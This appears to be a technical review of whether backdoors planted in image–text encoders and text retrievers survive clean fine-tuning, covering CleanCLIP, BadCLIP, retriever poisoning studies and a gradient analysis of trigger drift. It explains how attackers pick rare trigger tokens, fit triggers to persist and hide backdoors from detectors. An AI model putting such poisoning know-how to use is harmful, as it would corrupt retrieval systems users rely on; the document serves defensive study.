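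Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, help explain how both results can be right. They tried up to 14 learning rates for each cleaning loss. The contrastive loss alone could lower the backdoor's success rate, but only with a significant drop in accuracy. Ordinary contrastive training can therefore erase a backdoor from these models if it is aggressive enough, but a team checking its search quality would notice the damage.

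They also found that the effectiveness of CleanCLIP's combined loss depends heavily on which loss the poisoned model was originally trained with. For a model trained on six million pairs with the contrastive loss alone, they reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5% or less without reducing accuracy (23.76% before, 24.04% after). For a model whose original training also included the within-modality loss, reaching the same level cut accuracy from 23.86% to 13.05%. The likely reason, as in Kurita and colleagues' equation, is that a backdoor learned under a given loss is encoded in weights that already suit that loss, so further training with the same loss conflicts with it less.

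### Attacks built to last, and stronger cleaning

BadCLIP barely faded because Liang and colleagues fitted its trigger to the model. They adjusted the pixels of the patch, rather than using random noise, until images with it already lay close to banana captions and real banana photographs in the clean model's embedding space. Planting the backdoor then needed only small changes to the weights. Clean training also has little to correct, since any training that keeps bananas near the word "banana" helps keep the triggered images there too. After CleanCLIP, the attack's success rate was 74% with a patch fitted to the captions alone, 65% with one fitted to the photographs alone, and 88% with one fitted to both. Success was still 87% when the cleaning used pairs from a different collection.

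Simpler triggers can also survive. Singh, Croce and Hein (2026), in *Perturb and Recover*, replaced the noise in the patch with coloured stripes. In their tests, CleanCLIP cut the noise patch's success rate from 99.2% to 14.5% but left the stripes at 62.3%, and giving the within-modality loss more weight didn't help. They argue that CleanCLIP's altered images include noise-like distortions, so the model learns to ignore noise in particular. When they added stripes to the alterations, the method removed a striped trigger but still failed on a text watermark. If they are right, CleanCLIP worked partly because its alterations happened to resemble the triggers it was tested on.

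The PAR method is about the closest anyone has come to testing whether reorganising the embedding space destroys a backdoor. It keeps the contrastive loss and adds a term that pushes each encoder's embeddings away from the ones it produced when poisoned, until the average squared distance reaches 2.15. For unit vectors, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so an image's new embedding is typically almost orthogonal to its old one. The striped patch still triggered the backdoor 42.4% of the time. A higher threshold removed the backdoor completely, with some further loss of accuracy.

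That result makes sense if the image and caption embeddings all rotate together. Every vector then ends up far from its old position, but the similarities between them stay the same, so the model keeps its accuracy and the attack keeps working. A large movement of the embedding space is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the backdoor. The relevant measure is whether the triggered input moves relative to its target.

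Singh and colleagues also ran a retrieval test, which is closer to search and so more relevant to the documentation team. It measured how often a triggered image brought up the attacker's target among the first five captions. The results sometimes differed widely from those for classification. In one CLIP model with faint triangles as the trigger, PAR cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 15.9% in classification, but only from 99.9% to 91.5% in retrieval. The retrieval test was easier for the attacker because the target could appear in any of five positions, and it also used different captions.

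How a model is fine-tuned can matter as much as the attack. Singh and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to the poisoned model made by BadCLIP's designers, using 250,000 pairs instead of 100,000. The attack's success rate fell to 40.1%, less than half the 89.6% that Liang and colleagues had reported, though it was still 62.6% in retrieval. The kind of data also made a difference. On another model with the striped patch, the attack still succeeded 50.1% of the time after PAR training on 250,000 real image–caption pairs, but only 15.9% after training on the same number of computer-generated pairs. In retrieval, the success rate was 53.5% with real pairs and 22.6% with generated ones, which also made ordinary retrieval slightly better. This supports the claim that new kinds of data encourage forgetting, at least when the training also pushes the model away from its old state.

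Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, are more pessimistic about cleaning a finished contrastive model. They argue that cleaning usually lowers the model's quality and takes a lot of computing. They instead look for poisoned examples during the original training, which a team that downloads somebody else's encoder can't do.

The image–text studies support a weaker claim than erasure. Depending on the attack and the settings, ordinary contrastive training sometimes had no visible effect and sometimes removed most of a backdoor. Most of the large reductions that came with little drop in quality required an extra loss term designed to break the association between trigger and target.

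### From images to text

The contrastive loss, in-batch negatives and comparison by cosine similarity all carry over to text retrieval with little change, but the starting point may not. Bansal and colleagues' contrastive run repeated the loss the model had already trained on, with data from the same collection, so the model had little left to learn. That resembles the documentation team adapting a finished retriever to its tickets. Training a raw BERT for retrieval introduces a new objective, so its weights should move more.

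Bansal and colleagues did try a new objective. They fine-tuned the poisoned image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs, and the attack's success rate dropped to zero. Even 5,000 photographs were enough. This appears to be the best evidence for forgetting, but the learning rate was ten times higher than in the contrastive run, and a new classifier had replaced the captions to which the attacker had tied the trigger. That replacement alone can defeat an attack. Liang and colleagues froze a poisoned encoder, which left the backdoor in place, and trained only a new classifier on top. The noise patch then succeeded 0.18% of the time.

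However, the encoder did lose some of the backdoor. For one trigger, Bansal and colleagues compared the embedding of each image with that of its triggered copy. The distances they report correspond to an average cosine of 0.80 in a clean model, 0.19 in the poisoned one and about 0.65 after the classifier training, so the training undid most of the trigger's effect on the embeddings. This change in the encoder is the part of the result that is relevant to search, because a new output layer could not have protected a retriever.

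The distinction between the two kinds of loss is also less clear in text, because a retriever's ordinary training already compares texts with texts and might have some of the same effect as CleanCLIP's within-modality loss. But that loss compares an input with a slightly damaged copy of itself, which teaches the encoder to ignore small disturbances. A support question and the page that answers it differ in almost every word, so training on that pair doesn't teach the encoder to ignore a stray "cf". Training on pairs made by inserting or deleting random words would be a closer equivalent, but the team's tickets contain such pairs only by accident.

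Text triggers may survive fine-tuning better than image triggers. In all these image–text attacks the trigger was in the image, and a patch passes through the same filters as every clean photograph, so clean training changes how the model processes it from the first layer on. A rare token, by contrast, has its own input vector. Kurita and colleagues point out, in explaining their choice of triggers, that fine-tuning hardly changes this vector if the token seldom appears in the clean data. Fine-tuning does change the layers above, however, so the same vector may still have a different effect on the output.

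## What happened when backdoored retrievers were fine-tuned on clean data

The classifier results suggest that a backdoor would survive training on a few thousand support tickets. It could be less likely to survive in a retriever, where a smaller drift in the embeddings can break the attack. At least two groups have tested this. They planted an attack in a retriever, fine-tuned it on clean pairs of questions and passages, and attacked it again. Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that their backdoor had weakened. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their attack kept 81 to 94% of its effect. The documentation team's own training may weaken an attack more than either experiment did.

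### Up to 30 epochs of clean training

Xu and colleagues planted an untargeted backdoor in an E5 retriever, so that it returned irrelevant passages for questions containing the word "author". They trained it for two epochs on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. Then, acting as defenders, they trained the retriever on 27,500 clean pairs, using the ordinary retrieval loss with a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 256 and a temperature of 0.01. The training data came in groups of 16 candidate passages.

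The researchers tested the retriever after 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 epochs. By the end, the defender had trained it on 825,000 examples, counting repeats, nearly 14 times as many as the attacker had used. They re-encoded the whole Wikipedia collection for each test, so out-of-date document embeddings can't explain the results.

In each test, a search agent answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. It answered the questions with and without "author" inserted, and could search up to five times per question. The table shows the F1 score of the agent's answers. For each defence and benchmark, it gives the checkpoint with the highest F1 on triggered questions, which favours the defender.

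| Backdoor | Defence | HotpotQA clean | HotpotQA triggered | TriviaQA clean | TriviaQA triggered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untargeted | None | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| Untargeted | Clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| Untargeted | Pruning, then clean fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |
| Targeted | None | 57.04 | 28.07 | 71.15 | 48.67 |
| Targeted | Overwrite with many documents, then unlearn | 53.64 | 27.54 | 70.64 | 47.72 |
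| Targeted | Overwrite with one document, then unlearn | 55.96 | 25.99 | 70.99 | 47.97 |

On HotpotQA, clean fine-tuning never raised triggered F1 above its starting value of 25.62, and the best of the six checkpoints scored 25.46. That checkpoint scored 55.51 on clean questions, matching the original retriever before the attack. On TriviaQA, triggered F1 rose by 0.8 points. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone can be around 1.5 points, so both changes in triggered F1 could be noise.

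After fine-tuning on clean data, the performance gap between clean and triggered questions grew from 28.4 to 30.1 points on HotpotQA and shrank from 25.6 to 23.1 on TriviaQA. Survival, the share of the original gap that remained, was therefore 106% and 90%, without correcting for a control. About two thirds of the shrinkage on TriviaQA came from worse answers to clean questions, so the 90% figure overstates the defender's progress. Longer training didn't help, since the best checkpoint on both benchmarks was the first one, after five epochs.

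Pruning made no clear difference. The defender sets the smallest 30% of the weights in the network's linear layers to zero and keeps them at zero during clean fine-tuning. This would work if the backdoor depended on small weights that ordinary search doesn't need. The gaps afterward were 28.6 and 24.1 points.

### Overwriting and unlearning

Xu and colleagues also adapted BPO, a defence designed for image classifiers. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trains the model to respond correctly when that trigger appears. Because the two backdoors share weights, removing the known one might damage the unknown one too.

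In one version, the defender's trigger led each query to the correct document for some other query, and in the other it led every query to a single document. The researchers planted this backdoor over five epochs, then tested the model after two, five and ten epochs of unlearning. Both stages also included ordinary clean training.

The defence removed the backdoor that the defender had planted, but not the attacker's. In a check on 512 training pairs for the single-document version, the defender's document won 100% of the time after planting and 0% after unlearning, so a defender who tested only their own trigger would have concluded that the method worked. But triggered F1 was lower at every checkpoint than before the defence began, which means the attack did slightly more harm.

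With the many-document version, the gap between clean and triggered F1 on HotpotQA shrank from 29.0 to 26.1 points, but only because F1 on clean questions fell by 3.4 points. Triggered F1 also fell, by half a point.

The overwriting tests started from a different backdoored model than the clean fine-tuning and pruning tests. Their starting scores match the paper's targeted backdoor, which promotes the passage about Pavia Cathedral, while the starting scores for the other two match its untargeted one. The table therefore can't show which defence works better. It also has no result for the targeted backdoor after clean fine-tuning alone. The paper's baselines also vary, with the original E5 retriever scoring 55.5 on clean HotpotQA questions in the untargeted comparison and 59.4 in the targeted one. Only differences within a single series are informative, and small ones aren't worth interpreting.

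Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BPO was built for a different kind of model, and they leave a better retrieval version to future work. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against their adaptation of BPO to retrieval than against the general idea.

### What F1 can and can't show

The scores measure the agent's answers, which depend only partly on the retriever. Before any defence, the targeted backdoor put the Pavia passage in the top three in every round of every triggered TriviaQA search, and ranked it first in 99.96% of rounds. The agent still scored 48.67, presumably because the language model already knew many of the answers.

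Xu and colleagues didn't report how often the Pavia passage appeared after the defender's overwriting and unlearning, which would have measured survival directly, but F1 gives a rough idea. If the defence had freed 10% of triggered questions from the attack, and the agent had done as well on those as on clean questions, triggered F1 would have risen by about 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.2 on TriviaQA. The F1 scores would therefore reveal a collapse in attack success, but might not reveal a drop of a few percentage points.

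F1 also doesn't show gradual weakening of the backdoor, because the agent sees only three passages per search. If clean training moved the correct passage from rank 50,000 to rank 20, the answer would probably be just as bad.

The researchers ran no control for inserted triggers, but a control would make the survival figure more precise and probably wouldn't overturn it. On HotpotQA questions that already contained "author", F1 was 56.4 with the original E5 retriever and 21.7 with the backdoored one. On TriviaQA, it was 82.5 and 66.7. The researchers made this comparison only before clean fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning had erased the backdoor, the inserted word alone would have to lower a clean retriever's F1 on HotpotQA by about 30 points, which is hard to believe.

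### The defender's training data

The choice of training data limits the result more. The defender's 27,500 pairs came from the training set for Agentic-R, a retriever built for search agents. The attacker had also used 27,500 clean examples. Xu and colleagues don't say whether these were the same pairs, but the matching number suggests they were. The E5 model came from the Agentic-R project, so it had probably learned from this training set before the attack.

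If so, the clean fine-tuning mostly repeated what the model had already learned. In the classifiers that Shen, Ji and colleagues studied, new examples weakened a backdoor more than repeated ones did. The documentation team's tickets would be new to the retriever in both vocabulary and document type. Three epochs on unfamiliar pairs may therefore weaken a backdoor more than thirty epochs on familiar ones.

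It's also unclear whether the defender's data contained the trigger. "Author" is an ordinary word, so some of the clean questions may have included it, paired with the correct passage. The paper gives no count for the training pairs, but it reports that the word appears in 0.8% of questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% in MuSiQue, another benchmark that requires several facts per answer. At those rates, 27,500 pairs would include 220 to 825 questions with the trigger, and the defender would have trained on each of them up to 30 times.

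If the clean data included questions containing the trigger word, the backdoor survived repeated direct correction. That would be much more worrying than surviving fine-tuning on data without the trigger, which is all the experiment tested if the researchers had removed those questions. Searching the training file for the trigger word would show whether they were included.

Xu and colleagues tried to clean only the E5 models with the trigger "author", although they had also planted backdoors with the triggers "how" and "##", and in a second retriever called Contriever. "How" would have been a useful comparison, since a large set of questions is likely to contain it many times. They also recorded only one learning rate and one random seed. Kurita and colleagues used the same learning rate in their standard setting for classifiers, and found that a higher one damaged the backdoor much more.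 Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether a higher rate would have the same effect on a retriever's backdoor.

### An attack written into the weights

Liu and colleagues studied a different kind of tampering, called CareAttack. The attacker picks 100 questions, pairs each with five passages that support a false answer, and changes a small part of the retriever so that each question retrieves its own five passages. The question itself activates the attack, without a separate trigger, so CareAttack isn't quite a backdoor as earlier sections use the word. But as with a backdoor, a hidden association has to survive training on clean data that doesn't include it.

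The researchers ran the survival test on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open embedding model with about 600 million parameters. The clean data paired questions with relevant passages and excluded the 100 attacked questions. They chose the final checkpoint by its performance on ordinary questions, without checking how well the attack worked. The table gives the average number of malicious passages in the top five results. Natural Questions and MS MARCO are two widely used search benchmarks.

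| Benchmark | Original retriever | After the attack | After clean fine-tuning | Effect kept (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 4.29 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 4.80 | 94.3 |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 85.7 |

The original retriever's scores are high because the malicious passages are about the right subject, so it returns many of them even without the attack. On HotpotQA, it found 472 of the 500. The attack added only 28, and clean fine-tuning removed 4 of those, so the 85.7% for HotpotQA comes from a very small sample. MS MARCO is more informative because the attack added 297 passages there, of which fine-tuning removed 55.

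After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues measured only retrieval, while the "author" experiment measured only answers. Before fine-tuning, the language model LLaMA-7B gave the false answer to 29% of MS MARCO questions with Liu and colleagues' original retriever and 78% with the attacked one. The attacked retriever still returned more than four malicious passages per question on average after fine-tuning, so most of the increase in false answers probably remained.

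The last column of the table is calculated like the survival ratio, except that it subtracts the original retriever's score both times instead of using a fine-tuned control. If fine-tuning a clean model on MS MARCO raised its score from 1.87 to 2.37, because it became better at finding passages on the right subject, the attack's surviving effect would be (4.29 − 2.37)/(4.84 − 1.87), or about 65%. If the clean model's score instead fell to 1.37, survival would be 98%. The published 81.5% could therefore be noticeably too high or too low.

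The method of fine-tuning is a more serious limitation. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. They added these matrices to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The attack changed 1.58% of the model's weights, all in the feed-forward parts of three late layers. The clean training therefore never changed those weights, and could weaken the attack only indirectly, by changing the signals passing through the rest of the network.

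Many organisations use LoRA, so this is a realistic test, but it can't show what would happen if the documentation team fine-tuned all the weights. The account of the experiment also omits the number of training pairs and steps and the learning rate, so readers can't judge how much training the attack withstood.

### Other attacks on retrievers

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a backdoored search model for programming assistants, which look up existing code before writing new code. They trained CodeBERT, an encoder for code and ordinary language, to return vulnerable code when a query contained a common word such as "file". After they added ten vulnerable snippets to a collection of about 22,000, at least one reached the top five for 37 to 51% of the targeted queries. They tested whether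 three detection methods could find the poisoned snippets, but they did not test the effect of later fine-tuning on clean data.

Their attack would suit the missing experiment well. Its success rate is in the middle of the scale and can move in either direction, so even slight weakening should show up. The query words are also common in normal code search. "File" alone occurs in about 6% of the queries in their test set. Fine-tuning this retriever on clean data would therefore keep training it to match such queries with ordinary code. That would test the backdoor more severely than data containing neither half of the association.

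Li and colleagues do not report the success rate for a clean retriever searching the same collection with the ten snippets added, which the study needs as a control. They chose snippets that resemble common code, so a clean retriever might return some of them anyway.

Claims of robustness for other retriever attacks are often not about further training. The attack in *DisarmRAG* (2025) reportedly succeeds more than 90% of the time and resists inspection of the model's parameters, the use of several retrievers together, and anomaly detection. These defences leave the tampered weights unchanged, so an attack that defeats all of them could still fade during fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues likewise report that an attacker can make a backdoored retriever harder to detect while keeping the attack effective.

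*TrojanRAG* (2024) describes backdoors that work across various retrievers and language models. This is evidence that an attacker can use the method widely, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor in any one of those retrievers survives clean training. Clop and Teglia's attack, as Xu and colleagues summarise it, links queries on a chosen topic to a fixed document containing malicious instructions. The attacker plants this link by interfering with the retriever's own fine-tuning, so the attack's initial success shows what that training installed, not whether the link would survive if someone trained the retriever again.

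### Do the classifier results carry over?

The retriever results agree with the classifier results, but with so little clean data, agreement was likely. In the classifier experiments, Shen, Ji and colleagues' triggers mostly kept working until the clean data reached about 128,000 reviews. The retriever with the "author" backdoor was fine-tuned on 27,500 pairs, and going through them 30 times added no new examples. Counting repeats, E5's first training stage processed roughly 800 times as many pairs as the longest retriever fine-tuning run. A backdoor that survived all of Xu and colleagues' tests could still fade in training on that scale.

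The concern that retrieval requires more precision than classification hasn't been properly tested either. An untargeted backdoor needs very little precision because it works as long as the correct passages stay out of the top three, and a triggered query's embedding can drift a long way without moving closer to them. It therefore tolerates about as much drift as a backdoor in a two-category classifier. A targeted backdoor has to keep the query close to one passage among millions, so drift should weaken it sooner. The purification tests included only one targeted model, which was put through overwriting and unlearning and measured only by F1.

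CareAttack promotes particular passages, and it lost some of its effect after fine-tuning on clean data. But those passages were already on the topic of the question, which made the attack easier. On Natural Questions, the retriever ranked more than half of them in the top five before the attack. Keeping an unrelated page, such as one about an Italian cathedral, at the top of every search would be a harder test.

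Neither experiment started from a raw encoder, the case in which the weights should move most. If the documentation team downloaded a copy of BERT containing one of Shen, Ji and colleagues' fixed vectors and turned it into a retriever, triggered queries might still all get nearly the same embedding. But the attacker wouldn't know which page would be closest to it, just as they couldn't predict which label a classifier would assign. Unless the attacker can also place a document in the collection, the backdoor may survive only in an untargeted form that retrieves the same arbitrary page for every triggered query. An experiment on this case would have to measure separately whether triggered queries still cluster together after training and which documents they retrieve.

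## What clean contrastive training does to a trigger it never sees

When the clean data don't contain the trigger, a backdoor's survival depends on how far training on ordinary tickets moves the embedding of a triggered query. The experiments on retrievers measured the outcome after up to 30 epochs, but they varied too few settings to explain it. The gradient of the contrastive loss gives a rough idea of which settings should matter.

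### How a training step moves a clean query

Let $q$ be the embedding of a clean training query, $d_j$ the embeddings of the candidate documents, and $d^+$ the embedding of the right one. If similarity is the inner product, each candidate's share of the total weight in the InfoNCE formula is

$$
p_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot d_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot d_k/\tau)}
$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the right document's share, which splits into two terms:

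$$
L = -\frac{q \cdot d^+}{\tau} + \log \sum_k \exp(q \cdot d_k/\tau)
$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $q$ is $-d^+/\tau$. The derivative of the second is the average of all the candidates' embeddings, weighted by $p_j$ and divided by $\tau$. Adding them gives

$$
\nabla_q L = -\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(d^+ - \sum_j p_j d_j\Big)
$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the query towards the right document and away from the weighted average of the candidates. That average includes the right document itself. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) takes it out, which makes the formula easier to read:

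$$
\nabla_q L = -\frac{1-p^+}{\tau}\Big(d^+ - \sum_{j \neq +} \hat{p}_j d_j\Big)
$$

Here $p^+$ is the right document's share, and $\hat{p}_j$ are the wrong documents' shares, rescaled to add up to 1. The push is strong when the wrong documents hold much of the weight and fades as the right document's share grows. With the right document at a similarity of 0.80, one wrong document at 0.78 and a temperature of 0.01, the factor in front of the bracket is about 12. With the wrong document at 0.30, it is practically zero. Pairs that the retriever already ranks correctly by a clear margin therefore contribute almost nothing.

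(A retriever that uses cosine similarity follows the same formula, minus the part of the gradient that would only make the query's vector longer or shorter.)

The loss also moves documents, pulling the right one towards the query and pushing each wrong one away in proportion to its share $p_j$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) points out that the pull on the right document's similarity equals the pushes on all the wrong ones combined. Documents outside the candidate set get no gradient, and the attacker's page will usually be one of them.

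### How training reaches an unseen trigger

Let $q^*$ be the embedding of a ticket to which somebody has added the trigger "cf". If "cf" never occurs in the training data, $q^*$ doesn't appear in the loss, and training can change it only by changing the weights that produce it. Training affects the trigger's own input vector very differently from the rest of the network.

As Kurita and colleagues noted, fine-tuning hardly changes the input vector of a token that the clean data seldom contain. If the token is absent altogether, its vector gets no gradient, and only weight decay can change it. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies the vector by 1 − 0.0000002. After 10,000 steps,

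$$
(1 - 2\times10^{-5} \times 0.01)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.998
$$

The vector has lost 0.2% of its length, or about half that if the learning rate falls steadily to zero during training, as it often does. Without weight decay, the vector doesn't change.

This calculation assumes AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models, which applies the decay separately from the gradient. An older method adds the decay to the gradient, and Adam then rescales the sum. For an absent token the decay is the whole gradient, so Adam scales it up until each step changes a coordinate by about the full learning rate. A coordinate of 0.04 would reach zero after roughly 2,000 steps. A team using that method could erase a rare trigger's input vector without knowing the trigger existed, along with the vectors of every other word missing from its tickets.

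The trigger's individual tokens, not just the full string, have to be absent from the clean data. An encoder splits an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces, so a made-up code such as "qz71" might become pieces that also occur in the team's part numbers and would then get gradients from clean data. Attackers can avoid this problem by choosing a short token that is already in the vocabulary, as Kurita and colleagues did with "cf".

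Every text uses almost all the remaining weights. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of clean query $i$'s embedding with respect to the weights, $J^*$ the same matrix for the triggered query, and $g_i$ the gradient derived above. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the triggered embedding by approximately

$$
\Delta q^* \approx -\eta \sum_i J^* J_i^{\top} g_i
$$

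In a shared encoder, the training documents add terms of the same form. The product $J^* J_i^{\top}$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that moves the clean query also moves the triggered one. If the two queries used separate weights, the product would be zero and training would never change the backdoor. In practice they share most of their weights, and how far the triggered query drifts depends on the overlap, which none of the retriever experiments measured.

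The formula also shows that the drift may be small even when the overlap is large, because each clean ticket pulls towards a different page of the manual. When summed over thousands of tickets, many of these pulls cancel in $q^*$, leaving what they have in common plus some noise.

### When drift breaks the attack

Drift harms the attack only if it changes the ranking. Xu and colleagues define the margin between two documents as the difference between their similarities to the query. They note that raising every document's score equally can't change what the retriever returns. The attacker's page stays in the top three only while its margin over the third-best legitimate page is positive.

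The following numbers are invented. A triggered query has a similarity of 0.85 with the attacker's page and 0.60 with the third-best legitimate page, so the margin is 0.25. Every 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning lower the first similarity by 0.03 and raise the second by 0.02. The last column assumes that the starting margins of different triggered queries are spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.35 and all shrink at the same rate.

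| Steps | Attacker's page | Third-best legitimate page | Margin | Attack success rate, all queries (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 75 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 50 |
| 6,000 | 0.67 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 25 |
| 7,000 | 0.64 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0 |

The attack's success rate stays at 100% for the first 3,000 steps, even though the typical query's margin shrinks by more than half. The attack then disappears over the next 4,000 steps, although the rate of drift doesn't change.

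The spread of margins across triggered queries determines how suddenly the attack's success rate falls. Some attacks give every triggered text nearly the same embedding regardless of the question, so all triggered queries have nearly the same margin, and the success rate could fall from 100% to zero within a few hundred steps. If the embedding retains more information about the question, the success rate should decline gradually.

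The direction in which the triggered query moves matters as much as the distance. Suppose the two pages in the example have a similarity of 0.5 with each other and don't move. The query then has to turn at least 14 degrees before the attacker's page loses its lead, and 14 degrees is enough only if the query turns directly away from that page and towards the legitimate one. It could turn much further in other directions without changing which page ranks higher. This probably explains why the backdoor in Singh and colleagues' image–text model still worked after the whole embedding space had moved.

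### Success rates can hide real movement

Xu and colleagues' experiments on hiding a backdoor include a measured case of hidden drift. To blur the statistical traces that backdoor detectors use, the attacker plants a second backdoor with a decoy trigger and then removes it, as the defender does in the many-document version of the overwriting defence. Both stages include ordinary clean pairs, and neither deliberately uses the original trigger.

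For the targeted backdoor, which promotes the passage about Pavia Cathedral, the researchers measured both how often the passage reached the top three and the F1 score of the search agent's answers.

| Decoy training, steps (planting + removing) | HotpotQA: target in top three (%) | HotpotQA: triggered F1 | TriviaQA: target in top three (%) | TriviaQA: triggered F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.9 | 26.3 | 100.0 | 46.6 |
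| 40 + 40 | 99.7 | 30.3 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| 80 + 80 | 99.0 | 33.8 | 99.2 | 53.0 |
| 240 + 160 | 99.8 | 33.7 | 100.0 | 50.6 |
| 240 + 240 | 99.8 | 32.5 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

After 80 + 80 steps, the success rate had barely changed, but triggered F1 was more than six points higher on both benchmarks. Clean F1 rose by only 2.2 points on HotpotQA and hardly at all on TriviaQA, so the gap between clean and triggered questions shrank to 81% of its original size on HotpotQA and 72% on TriviaQA. Most likely, the target passage kept its place while better passages took the other two. That would mean triggered queries had moved back towards the right passages but not yet away from the target.

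The trend didn't continue in the longer runs, which did no better than 80 + 80. The defender's version of the procedure, which lasted several epochs, made triggered answers slightly worse. It also used a different penalty on the size of the weights, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable. Still, these results look more like fluctuation than the steady decline in the invented table. They also aren't a pure test of an unseen trigger, because a retriever that has learned to ignore one inserted word may get better at ignoring others.

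### Learning rate and steps

Adam rescales gradients so that a typical step changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. How far a weight moves overall depends on whether successive steps go in the same direction. Xu and colleagues' longest clean fine-tuning run took about 3,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. A weight would move by 0.064, more than the size of a typical weight in BERT, if every step moved it in the same direction by the full learning rate, but by only about 0.001 if the steps went in random directions.

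Doubling the learning rate doubles both distances. Doubling the number of steps doubles the distance for steady pushes but increases it by only 41% for random ones, because random steps partly cancel.

Kurita and colleagues' classifier results fit random movement better than steady pushes, since a learning rate 2.5 times as high weakened their backdoor far more than four times as many steps did. Steady pushes would have made the extra steps more damaging. With random movement, the higher learning rate would multiply the drift by 2.5 and the extra steps would only double it, so their results would make sense if the backdoor fails somewhere between those two amounts of drift. A breaking point chosen to fit two numbers isn't strong evidence, but the prediction is easy to test on a retriever.

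New data should produce gradient updates that point in a more consistent direction than those from repeated data, which would fit the finding that new examples damaged Shen, Ji and colleagues' backdoors more. When the encoder already ranks the right page clearly first, the factor $1-p^+$ is close to zero, and much of the remaining gradient is noise from the choice of batch. On the documentation team's first pass over unfamiliar tickets, many right pages would still rank below wrong ones, and the corrections would have something in common, such as the need to tell one product name from another.

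### Temperature

With Adam, the temperature matters mainly through the weights $p_j$. A low temperature also makes the gradient larger through the factor $1/\tau$, but this has little effect because Adam rescales its steps, and multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves them almost the same.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* explains that at a low temperature, training mainly pushes away the wrong documents most similar to the query. If two wrong documents score 0.02 and 0.10 below the right one in similarity, the first gets 2.2 times the weight of the second at a temperature of 0.1. At 0.01, it gets almost 3,000 times the weight, and the second hardly affects the training step.

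The temperature also determines when a pair stops contributing to training. Suppose all 127 wrong pages in a batch of 128 trail the right one by 0.10 in similarity. At a temperature of 0.01, the wrong pages together hold 0.6% of the weight, so the encoder has little left to learn from the pair. At 0.05 they still hold 94.5%, and the right page would need a lead of 0.50 to bring that down to 0.6%. Training at a higher temperature therefore rearranges the embedding space more, which should mean more drift and a greater risk to the backdoor.

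Batch size has a related effect. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) works through a case in which the right document has a cosine similarity of $C$ with the query and each of the $N-1$ wrong ones has $-C$. The size of the gradient is

$$
\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\right| = \frac{2(N-1)/\tau}{(N-1) + \exp(2C/\tau)}
$$

At a temperature of 0.25 and with perfect separation ($C = 1$), the gradient is 0.003 for two candidates, 0.04 for 16 and 0.33 for 128. The last value is about 4% of the gradient at $C = 0$, so the loss still produces a gradient even though the ranking can't improve. Larger batches should therefore prolong the drift at moderate temperatures. At E5's temperature of 0.01, the effect of batch size disappears in this idealised case because exp(200) is far larger than any realistic number of candidates.

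Xu and colleagues' clean fine-tuning used a temperature of 0.01 throughout, so it doesn't test any of these predictions.

### When clean pairs contain the trigger

A common word is a riskier trigger for the attacker. If the trigger is "author", a clean training pair may match a query containing it with the correct document, in which case the loss includes $q^*$.

A triggered pair gets an unusually strong correction. The backdoored encoder puts the query in the wrong place, so wrong documents get nearly all the weight and $1-p^+$ is close to 1. For the ordinary pair in the earlier example, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.78, $1-p^+$ was 0.12, so a triggered pair would count for about eight times as much.

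Xu and colleagues showed in their overwriting test that this kind of correction can completely remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. They also briefly applied it to the attacker's trigger, in an optional stage meant to make the targeted backdoor harder to detect. The stage lasted 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.000008 and changed only the last two layers. Its training data included questions with "author" inserted, paired with their correct documents.

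A short stage of training on corrective pairs, applied after 40 + 40 steps of decoy training, raised triggered F1 from 30.3 to 36.4 on HotpotQA and from 50.1 to 53.9 on TriviaQA. The Pavia passage still reached the top three for almost 99% of questions, but the share of HotpotQA search rounds in which it ranked first fell from 98.7% to 95.1%. The 30-epoch clean run involved about 400 times as much training, measured as steps times learning rate, yet it brought no clear improvement. The comparison favours the corrective pairs, because the clean run was on an untargeted backdoor and the short stage also used other loss terms, including one that pulled embeddings towards those of the original clean retriever, which a defender wouldn't have.

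Even so, the contrast makes it less likely that the 27,500 pairs in the clean run included hundreds of questions with "author" that had their full corrective effect. The researchers may have filtered such questions out, or the encoder may have learned to treat a natural "author" differently from an inserted one, much as Shen, Ji and colleagues' encoder learned to respond only to unusually frequent uses of "the".

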